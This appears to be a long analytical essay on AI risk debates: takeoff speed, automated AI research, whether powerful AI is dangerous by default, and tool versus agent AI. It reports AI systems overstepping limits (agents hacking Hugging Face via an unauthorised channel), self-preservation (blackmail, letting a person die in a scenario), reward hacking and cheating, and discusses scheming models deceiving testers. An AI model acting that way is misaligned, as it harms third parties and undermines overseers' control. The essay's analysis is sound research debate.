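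Thorstad's argument from hardware to intelligence rests partly on evidence that exponentially better hardware has produced only linear gains in fields such as chess. But Ord notes that the usual chess rating, Elo, is a logarithm of playing strength. A steady rise in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. So this evidence does not establish slow growth without a reason to measure progress by Elo.

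The argument about bottlenecks holds up best. Thorstad's critics reply that developers can often replace one input with another, for example by using more computing power to generate data, and that AI became superhuman at chess and Go despite any bottlenecks. These games are a rather favourable case, though, because a computer can play one to the end and learn at once who won. Evidence from AI companies can help settle whether AI research is more like Go or more like running a laboratory.

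### Slow and still dangerous

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agrees with Hanson that the change would be gradual and with Yudkowsky that it could be disastrous. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At recent rates, output takes around two decades to double, so even a slow takeoff would bring much faster growth than any in history.

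Christiano's argument is about competition. Before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, somebody will probably be able to build a slightly worse one, and companies will build it because it would still be very valuable. AI should therefore transform the economy before a superintelligence appears. Yudkowsky's best counterexample is again evolution, in which a fairly modest change from ape brains to human brains had an abrupt and enormous effect. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies are trying at every step to make their systems useful, so they should leave fewer large gains for a later project to discover suddenly. Yudkowsky is much less confident that researchers and investors reliably find such gains.

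Christiano's view drops the assumption that people can correct AI if it develops gradually. People can fix only the faults they notice while they can still act. If a system conceals its aims or behaves well only while it is weak, its makers may learn little from a long series of reassuring tests. A company that sees a problem may also keep selling the product because its rivals won't stop. Four years is also a short time for governments to notice a danger and agree on rules. The best reply is that years of experience with weaker systems must help to some extent, but this seems right to me only for faults that appear early. A gradual takeoff lowers the value of working from first principles long in advance, but it may well raise the value of research done once the systems exist.

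### AI research done by AI

When the debate came out as a book, a writer for Econlib objected that observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination. There was little to observe in 2013, but AI systems now do much of the work of building AI systems.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff used chatbots for short pieces of code from 2023 and, by 2025–2026, had agents that could write and edit whole files. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents at the company rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late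 August.

These figures measure how much work AI systems are doing, not how much faster research is going. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings behind the 26%, and it has found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The two findings are compatible, because if AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would require automating half the work, and a tenfold increase would require 90%. This is only a rough guide, since AI can also speed up the work that people still do. In August 2026 people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see the beginning of a self-improvement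 loop, while others see better office tools, like the spreadsheets that replaced paper.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to calculate whether the loop can sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They conclude that this requires each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI capability that combines results from many tests, to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

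The calculation assumes that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both been tripling every year, so a given percentage increase in effort eventually produces the same percentage increase in efficiency. Judging by past models, a 15% gain in efficiency raises a model's score on the index by about one point. If a one-point gain makes research 15% more productive, it therefore leads to another one-point gain. If it raises productivity by less than that, each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

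They estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They also cite a survey in which technical workers gave estimates between 1.4 and 2 times, which would imply only 2% to 4% per point.

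The threshold is just as uncertain. They mention another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. Using that in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, below 9%. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than they assume, each unit of effort is achieving less and the threshold is higher. The loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, and the benefit from each point appears to be rising.

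AI progress could also accelerate and then stall. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI finds a way to do one of them with almost none. The total falls by about half, and further work on that process saves almost nothing. AI might also become very good at problems with quickly checkable answers, including parts of AI research, while improving slowly at messier work. In a note published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, two of the researchers behind the paper write that the evidence for any of these bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

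Other experts are more alarmed. The machine-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote GovAI's September 2026 paper, as Stan reported in *The window for action may close* (2026). Their co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Together they argue that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. Years of progress might then take months or less. But they accept that limited hardware, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent such an intelligence explosion, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

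In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) put the chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Such automation need not lead to an intelligence explosion. In August 2025, forecasters considered whether the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029, which would be closer to an explosion. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (a generalist with an excellent forecasting record) gave it 8%.

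### How the predictions of 2008 have fared

Hanson was right that AI would need many contributions. Training runs have used four to five times more computing power each year since 2010, and the leading companies have been doubling or tripling their staff annually, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect. No small team has overtaken the world with a few insights. OpenAI and Anthropic reported extensive automation of their research within weeks of each other, as one would expect if competitors stay close.

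Hanson was less accurate about which kind of AI would come first. He expected software copies of human brains to arrive before machines designed from scratch, and he defended Cyc, a project whose staff typed common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. He liked Cyc because he thought a mind's stock of knowledge mattered more than its design. That view has held up better than the project, and some researchers now attribute most improvements in algorithms to better data.

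Yudkowsky was right that designed AI would come before copied brains. He was also right to single out AI's contribution to its own improvement, which Hanson found hard to distinguish from ordinary tool-making. But Yudkowsky left little room for years of commercially useful systems that are superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others. Researchers have been able to study faults in real systems during those years, which weakens the case for having done the specialist work long beforehand.

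His central prediction, that progress would become explosive once AI could improve itself without people, remains untested because people are still involved. Steady progress under human direction counts against it only slightly, since he expected the sharp change to come later. Outsiders would also find it hard to see the change coming. Ord suggests requiring companies to report how long each cycle of improvement takes. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of their research budgets that companies spend on running AI systems that do research.

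## Would a powerful AI be dangerous by default?

An AI that suddenly gained overwhelming power would be harmless, perhaps even welcome, if its goals were close to ours. The case for friendly AI research therefore also depends on the claim that, by default, its goals would probably not be close to ours. "By default" means that developers keep using their usual methods and nobody makes a special breakthrough in safety. In 2010 the argument for this claim was scattered across many blog posts, and a critic had to piece it together himself before he could dispute it.

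### The Scary Idea

Ben Goertzel was trying to build AGI. The Singularity Institute had helped to fund his open-source project OpenCog in 2008, he had held the title of director of research there, and he was still one of its advisers. But when he blogged about his work, people influenced by the institute left many comments saying they hoped he would fail. One commenter compared building an AGI without being certain of its safety to committing the Holocaust.

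In reply, Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, gave the commenters' belief a name. The Scary Idea is that progress towards advanced AGI, without a design that is provably safe or something close to it, is highly likely to bring an involuntary end to the human race. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear logical argument for this. The full essay, which IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies) also carried, reconstructs one from four claims:

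1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would probably soon develop into something with little respect for them.
3. Once AI reaches a certain level, a fast takeoff is fairly likely, and people could do little to stop it.
4. A fast takeoff that doesn't start from a provably friendly design will very probably produce an AI that does not respect people's right to exist.

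Goertzel agreed that the conclusion makes sense if one accepts these claims. He found the first reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other minds. He doubted the rest. He thought human values were fairly robust, because they have changed a great deal over time and already take many forms. He did not expect a fast takeoff until an AI had very obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever human, and he had no firm view of how an apparently friendly AI would turn out after such a takeoff. He accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but he thought the institute's supporters had shown only that a frightening outcome was possible, not that it was likely. He worried more about malicious people using early AGI for destruction.

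The claim that Goertzel found most plausible is weak support for the argument that a powerful AI would be dangerous by default, because developers won't pick a mind at random. They choose what a system learns from, test it and discard versions that behave badly. The rarity of friendly minds among all possible minds matters only if this process resembles a random draw, and much of the later debate is about how far it does. His second claim slightly misstated the main worry. A reader on LessWrong pointed out that the worry was mainly that it is very hard to give a machine roughly human values in the first place, rather than that such values would drift.

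Goertzel proposed instead to build early systems such as artificial toddlers, robot butlers and scientists' helpers, study their ethics as well as their abilities, and then decide collectively whether to go on. He also considered the harm of delay, since many people die every day of things that an advanced AGI might cure. Companies have since built the scientists' helpers and researchers do study their behaviour, but people have not decided collectively whether to go on.

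### Why nearly human might not be enough

Yudkowsky had explained in early 2009 why he thought small errors could ruin everything. In *Value is Fragile*, he argued that a future not shaped by a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals would contain almost nothing of worth. He asked readers to imagine a mind with nearly all human values but no dislike of repetition. It might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery or falling in love without caring whether there was a real discovery or a real lover. A third might make real discoveries but put no value on conscious experience, so that nobody was there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky wasn't sure that the last was possible.)

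Yudkowsky was in effect claiming that several human values, though not all, multiply instead of adding up. If ten independent goods each contributed a tenth of the future's value, losing one would remove 10% of it. If the future's value were instead the product of ten factors, it would be zero if any one of them were zero.

Some readers objected that boredom would appear in almost any capable agent, because an agent that never tries anything new gets stuck. Yudkowsky's essay had already answered that such an agent would explore only as much as was useful for its goals, then repeat the best option it had found, whereas humans want some novelty for its own sake. His answer seems right about boredom, but the examples all concern minds that control the whole future and pursue a fixed set of values as far as possible. They tell us less about an AI that has roughly human values, shares the world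 with people and can learn that they object.

The related claim that human values are complex made writing an AI's goals by hand look hopeless. Arbital's *Complexity of value* cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that are good in themselves and argues that nobody could encode it in one page of Python. Language models seem to have removed this obstacle, because they learn about human values from enormous amounts of text and can discuss them in detail.

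Yudkowsky's defenders reply that what a machine knew was never the main problem. *Value is Fragile* supports them. In it, Yudkowsky considers the objection that a superintelligence would notice its goals were wrong and rewrite them, and he answers that the machine would judge any change by the goals it already had. A machine that wanted only paperclips could understand why people dislike a universe full of them. The success of language models therefore answers Arbital's point about code but leaves open whether training makes a system care about the values it can describe.

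### Six premises and 5%

Goertzel's complaint that nobody had set out the argument lost most of its force when Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. He was concerned with AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people.

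| Premise, for the years up to 2070 | Probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
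| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called his estimate of about 5% highly unstable. When he used low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Fairly small changes to the premises' probabilities would be enough to do this. For example, if the third and fifth premises each get 60% instead of 40%, and the fourth gets 80%, the product is 14%.

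On the third premise, Carlsmith distinguished a system that would not seek power under any circumstances from one that doesn't seek it in the circumstances it actually meets. He expected the first to be very difficult to build, but was much less sure that the second would be. Developers can limit a system's abilities and monitor its behavior, and ordinary testing should reveal many problems before release. A system could deceive its testers, but only if it cared about being released, had enough to gain from it and escaped detection. He did not know how common that combination would be.

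Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought the true figure was far higher. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he assigned 85%, 95% and 95% to the three premises of a shorter version of the argument, which multiply to about 77%. He attributed part of the gap to what MIRI's circle calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People who want to look reasonably uncertain put each step near 50%, so an argument with n steps ends up near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Three steps give 12.5% and six give about 1.6%. People also forget to update on the earlier steps. If the first three surprising predictions on a list have already come true, whoever wrote the list probably understood something, so the remaining predictions deserve a much higher probability than they did at the start.

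Soares showed that the same method could produce the opposite conclusion. Suppose humanity will survive to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and work on it competently. A cautious person might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes the chance of survival 22.5%. Carlsmith had tried to correct for framing by restating his argument in terms of survival, but in his version any one of the conditions was enough to save humanity, so the chance of survival was bound to look high.

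Carlsmith replied that some outcomes really do require many things to happen, and that multiplying probabilities is then correct, as when someone predicts that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning. The skill is in identifying the steps that an outcome really depends on. He thought that most of his premises were part of almost any story in which AI seizes power, whereas a critic can easily deny that survival takes 20 years of preparation. He did accept that something might link the later premises, such as a fast takeoff, general incompetence in governments and companies, or Yudkowsky being right about most things. But the difficulty of the technical problem has no obvious connection with the date when AGI arrives.

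Soares's numbers suggest that the number of steps matters less than he feared. He got 69% using all six premises and 77% using three, a difference of eight percentage points, while his estimate was more than sixty points higher than Carlsmith's. Two premises account for the largest part of that gap. Soares put the third at 90% and the fifth at 95%, each more than twice Carlsmith's figure.

On the fifth premise, they disagreed about warnings. Carlsmith expected power-seeking systems to cause smaller disasters first, and governments to respond, perhaps with bans. Soares thought that few systems would be strong enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone. He also expected people to waste any warning they got. Covid had cost about $10 trillion, and he predicted that the world would still not stop the research that makes dangerous viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found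 this example fairly compelling, but pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that drew a strong reaction. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people and the whole world knew it, he expected research bans and even threats of war against countries that continued the research. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but didn't expect a disaster of that size.

### Useful is not the same as pursued

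Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises depend on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts for the sake of argument that power is useful, but separates three claims that statements of the idea usually conflate. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would therefore pursue it. The third, and the only one that leads to catastrophe, is that they would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

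Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people seek some money or influence, but few commit serious crimes for it, and hardly any want total control of the world. So an AI would need more than imperfect goals to be dangerous. A system that slightly overvalues situations in which people drink green tea is strictly misaligned, but not a cause for concern. A dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to the disempowerment of humanity, or value something else so highly that enough of it would outweigh any harm to people.

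Thorstad thinks mathematical results do not close the gap. The best-known theorem, published by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, aims to show that for "most" reward functions, in a technical sense, an agent does better by keeping its options open. Being switched off removes nearly all of an agent's options, so the theorem implies that many agents have a reason to avoid it. But an agent can prefer to stay on without being willing to ruin everyone else to stay on, and the theorem counts all possible reward functions rather than the ones developers are likely to produce.

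The distinction between the three claims is useful, and Thorstad is right that defenders often argue for the first and then rely on the third. His positive evidence is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. A model's answer to a hypothetical question shows what it has learned to write, which is a poor guide to what an agent will do with real tools and a target to reach. The comparison with people also works only if the AI has something like a human conscience, which is part of what is in dispute.

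### What training puts into a network

Katja Grace, who runs the surveys at AI Impacts, criticized the argument from inside the field in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She outlined the basic case (superhuman AI will have goals, the goals will be bad, and the future will therefore be bad) and listed the holes she saw in it. One is the assumption that human values are fragile, so that an AI that learned them slightly wrong could be dangerous. She pointed out that faces are also complicated to describe, and a face without a nose is badly wrong, yet image generators learn to produce convincing faces from examples. AI systems might likewise learn human values well enough for the remaining errors not to matter.

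The usual answer is that producing a typical face is easier than finding the most face-like image possible. A program that searches for whatever scores highest with a face detector may find a strange pattern that no person would call a face. Similarly, an AI that acts on an approximate picture of human values may be fine in familiar situations but go wrong when it searches for extreme ways to satisfy them. How much this matters depends on how hard the AI optimizes. Grace also argued that the same reasoning would make companies an existential threat, since their goals differ from humanity's and their abilities exceed any individual's, yet they have not destroyed us. Companies, though, are made of people and depend on them. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answered her list point by point. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that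 AI is an existential risk*, put the argument about competent agents with the wrong goals first and list nine others.

Many pessimists rely on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. On this view, developers who reward an AI for being helpful may likewise get a mind that wants something else. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, disputed the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He argued that evolution shaped brains only indirectly, through a genome that builds a brain with certain rewards, and that the brain then learns from its own experience. A person who eats ice cream, for example, finds it rewarding and comes to want more. In Pope's view, this learning is the process that most resembles AI training, and it leaves people wanting roughly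 what their brains rewarded.

Pope has the stronger case on how much control developers have. Evolution could adjust only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and nothing that a person learns in life. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection in the network a little after each batch of examples. But it can respond only to what the network does in training. Researchers once trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, and it also learned to value keys for their own sake. When it was later given plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Wanting keys and wanting open chests had led to much the same behaviour in training, so gradient descent did little to favour one goal over the other. Pope's side expects broader training to separate such goals, and it probably does for mistakes like this one. But the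 pessimists worry mainly about a system that behaves well in training because it understands that it is in training, and more examples do not obviously help with that.

Pope and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, then attacked the idea that an AI is likely to have bad goals because there are so many possible bad goals. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), they observed that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything. If a network is trained on the answers to ten of twenty yes-or-no questions, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to answer the other ten that fit the training, and only one is entirely right. If every way were equally likely, the network would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. Real networks do far better than chance on new examples, because training strongly favours some solutions over others.

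This refutes the simplest counting argument, including Goertzel's first claim as a premise about real AI. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that he never relied on the simple version. He would count the programs that a network might learn and give more weight to simpler ones. Programs that memorise the training examples are then rare, so the argument correctly predicts that networks generalise. Programs that pursue some goal of their own and behave well in order to be released may still be common. But this version needs an estimate of how simple such a scheming program is compared with an honest one, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that. I think the counting argument gives a reason to look for hidden goals, but no good basis for assigning them a high probability.

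### The book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares put their case to the general public in September 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that developers who use anything like current methods will get an AI whose preferences are complicated, practically impossible to predict and almost certainly not in line with ours. Once the AI was powerful enough, it would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They also argued that engineers could not correct it by trial and error, because they can test their ideas only while the AI is too weak to kill everyone, and the ideas have to work the first time it is strong enough to do so.

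The sharpest attack came two months later from the founders of Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the book relied on parables and offered almost no evidence from real systems. They wanted a theory that could be tested on systems that come before an unfriendly superintelligence. They argued that millions of people use AI every day in situations unlike its training, and hardly anybody catches it plotting to kill everyone. When Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss friendly behaviour as the product of training, the critics reply that one could dismiss anything this way, even a colleague's homemade cookies, which might be part of a plan to poison the office.

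The book's online appendix does list misbehaviour by real systems, including Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail, models choosing to let a person die in a made-up scenario to save themselves, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots flattering users or encouraging their delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this behaviour to alien drives, but Barnett and colleagues think the drives are human, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was himself human. They add that such behaviour is rare.

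A LessWrong user called S.K. answered the essay paragraph by paragraph. S.K. pointed out that some chatbots developed an obsession with spirals, which is hard to describe as a human drive, and that nobody had to trick Grok into its outburst, which followed its developer's instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. S.K. added that human drives are not very reassuring if a whole country could adopt Nazism. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued similarly that one ordinary human who became superintelligent would already be dangerous, because that person's preferences would differ from everybody else's. Whether AI is "alien" therefore matters less than both sides suggest, and less than whether it would respect people it no longer needed.

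S.K. also answered the point about everyday good behaviour, arguing that no existing model could take over the world or survive without people, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. This reply is coherent, but those who use it have to accept that long periods without bad behaviour count against the alien-drives theory, a little at a time. Suppose that theory implies a 95% chance that a present-day chatbot behaves well, and the rival theory implies 99%. Good behaviour is then only slight evidence against the alien-drives theory, while bad behaviour favours it by five to one. Those who argue this way should also state their percentages in advance, which they rarely do. Among millions of users, a few alarming episodes are nearly certain on either theory, so a list of episodes is weak evidence unless it includes how often they happen and in what circumstances.

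Barnett and colleagues make a stronger case that the argument for AI danger is unfalsifiable than that AI will be safe. Companies made language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, finding faults and fixing them, and Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI can partly resist control, as Microsoft can now. Whether that period is long enough to find and fix the faults depends on the speed of takeoff, and successful repairs are no evidence about faults that stay hidden. A theory may also be hard to test because of its subject, especially if the subject is a patient, deceptive agent whose existence would be difficult to disprove. That difficulty is a problem for anyone deciding whether to release an AI, as well as for the book.

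Some people who expect trouble do not share the book's view of present systems. In late 2025 Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a safety researcher, argued on LessWrong that alignment would happen by default, largely because current models already seemed to mean well. Hubinger replied in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He agreed that most current models were fairly well aligned, but thought the difficult part would come when people could no longer check the systems' work, and when developers trained them on long tasks in which gathering resources and influence helps produce a good result.

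Steven Byrnes, who studies how AGI might resemble the brain, said in late 2025 that current models could be misleading. He argued that people have an inborn drive to win others' approval, and that much of what we call decency grows out of it. Language models imitate people who have that drive. A future AI that owed its abilities mainly to trial and error might lack it, and would then be far more ruthless than anything we are used to. Barnett and colleagues note that a child raised where everybody condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too, and conclude that you get what you train for. On Byrnes's account, the child absorbs the rule because it has the human drive for approval. His argument depends on his forecast about future training methods, but if he is right, AI behaviour should get worse as companies rely more on trial and error and less on imitation.

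### The agents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing a large group of AI agents on hacking tasks when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. In August, METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that these agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

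Pessimists can point out that nobody asked for this behaviour. The agents had a narrow task, and they acquired access and allies they were not supposed to have because these helped with it. Instrumental convergence predicts this even for agents without strange or malicious final goals. OpenAI also did not notice in time. The attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI identified its own agents as the probable attackers only on 20 July.

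People who doubt the argument for doom interpret the same facts differently. The agents were apparently trying to get a high score, which is close to what developers reward, so this looks like a familiar fault on a larger scale. In November 2025, more than seven months before the attack, Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the job properly) among the most plausible future risks. The agents were also taking a hacking test, so they were supposed to attack computers, and only the target was wrong. They made no known attempt to gain lasting power over anyone. OpenAI also found out about the attack, let outsiders investigate, and later held back a model that failed its tests.

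In Thorstad's terms, the incident is good evidence for the second claim, that agents will pursue useful forms of power when nobody wants them to. Chatbots' decent answers to moral questions are now a weaker reason to doubt that claim. The incident is little evidence for the third claim, because the agents' aim, as far as METR could tell, was limited to the test. The number of attackers adds less evidence than it seems to, because their decisions were far from independent if they were copies of the same few models reading each other's messages. It would be most useful to learn how often similar agents exceed their limits in ordinary work, where nobody has told them to attack anything.

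The events also bear on the argument between Carlsmith and Soares about warnings. Damage in 2026 was far less than a trillion dollars, yet OpenAI still gave up a planned release, which is more caution than we would expect if warnings are wasted, as Soares predicts. But he was predicting how a whole civilisation would respond, including the developers who care least, and OpenAI's decision was voluntary and concerned one model.

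## Could AI be built as a tool instead of an agent?

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky argued that advanced AI would normally just display its answers, and that the Singularity Institute had overlooked this possibility. By contrast, the agents that broke into Hugging Face could send commands to other computers. If they could only have displayed a plan of attack, somebody at OpenAI would have had to read it and choose to carry it out. If Karnofsky was right, the argument about power-seeking applied to a kind of machine that nobody needed to build, and research on making such machines friendly was worth much less.

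### Karnofsky's critique

Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, and people kept asking him to evaluate the institute. In a post for GiveWell (2010) he had written that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. Two years later, Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, set out his reasons at length. He had three main objections to its argument:

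1. Even an AI whose makers had carefully designed it to be Friendly would be extremely dangerous.
2. The institute neglected the difference between a tool, which gives people information, and an agent, which acts.
3. The institute's scenario depended on many specific assumptions. Karnofsky thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

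He gave two reasons for the third objection. First, specialised programs might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any earlier theory would be useless. Second, programmers tended to call software intelligent when it did what they wanted, and judged Siri, Apple's voice assistant, by how helpful it was, so friendliness might come with intelligence in any successful product. Companies now train chatbots to be helpful, but a system that gives helpful answers may still have other aims.

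Karnofsky also mentioned some more familiar doubts. AGI might be a long way off, it might prefer bargaining with people to attacking them, or it might be less powerful than the institute expected. Humans, for example, are far more intelligent than mosquitoes and would like to be rid of them, but have not managed it. If these had been his only objections, he would have found the institute's case strong.

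He was equally critical of the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements and no achievements that an outsider could easily test. Its staff seemed to believe that they were unusually rational, but he saw no good evidence of it. He had enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, but he pointed out that someone can write well about basketball without being any good at it. The institute also seemed to spend little time on the theory it hoped would save the world. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He considered existential risk a promising cause, but advised donors who cared about it to save their money for future organisations.

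Muehlhauser read a draft, and Karnofsky printed his response at the top. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but not answered by the institute "in clear argumentative writing". He put the complaint about tool AI in the second group. Yudkowsky added in the comments that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it.

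### A planner that only reports

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Nothing in the program depends on whether anyone takes the route, so tricking people into taking it would serve no purpose.

He had developed the idea the year before in a phone call and a series of emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped to create Skype and who supported the institute. In the exchange that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published, Karnofsky wrote a few lines of pseudocode for what he called a "Google Maps AGI". The program would work like this:

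1. Work out what the user wants, and turn it into a way of scoring outcomes.
2. Use a fixed set of data to predict the outcome of each possible action.
3. Score the predicted outcomes and keep the action with the highest score.
4. Report that action to the user and explain its likely consequences.

In symbols, the program looks for the action *a* that makes U(P(*a*, D)) as large as possible, where D is the data, P predicts the outcome and U scores it. An agent could do the same calculation, but would then carry out the best action instead of reporting it. Karnofsky argued that if programmers could write the calculation as a separate step, they could always choose to have the program report the result. Nearly all existing software allowed this choice, so he thought people should picture AGI the same way by default. He also thought such a tool could help people work out how to build a safe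 agent, and would do it so well that earlier work on the problem would no longer matter.

Karnofsky replied to the usual objections. If a tool needed more data, its output could state this and give the reason. If people used it to improve its own code, they could stop the process after a set number of rounds, and the result would be a better tool. Somebody might still launch an agent to get ahead of competitors, but a person that reckless would not delay the project to apply a theory of friendliness. He concluded that the world would need security measures to stop such people, and that the theory would not help.

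Tallinn thought the tool was unstable, because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that kept asking it what to do and then did it. He imagined one that repeatedly asked which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. He also expected competing groups to feel pressure to reduce the time their systems spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps does not drive a car unless someone connects it to one, and that doing so was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He was more worried that somebody would use the tool to take over the world. He expected people to connect software to an acting agent only when they were very confident it was safe.

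Tallinn took Karnofsky to believe that the first AGI would almost certainly be a tool of this kind, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create a different kind of AGI. Tallinn gave this combination a probability below 10% simply because it had "too many ANDs", and probably below 1% after considering the other evidence. Karnofsky replied that this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough. A year later, Karnofsky also objected that the institute's scenario combined too many conditions.

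### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky in June 2012, arguing that a planner and an agent would be much more similar in their internal workings than in their outward behavior. He said both would need a model of the world and a way of identifying the user and the user's wishes within it, so both would need people who could look at the mathematics and see what might go wrong. He compared Karnofsky's view to supposing that an expert in selling oranges more efficiently could not do the same for bananas.

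He also thought that the pseudocode hid the hard parts. It has the program consider every possible action, but even Google Maps does not check every route. A real planner has to search selectively, so its suggestions depend on how it searches as well as how it scores the results. Some problems also require new methods. Researchers took about 30 years to produce a program that could solve any position of the Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, and a planner that did better would have to do original computer science. Karnofsky had pictured the prediction step as a copy of whatever human brains do, running on faster hardware. Yudkowsky replied that people had solved the cube by first inventing a better method than the one in their heads.

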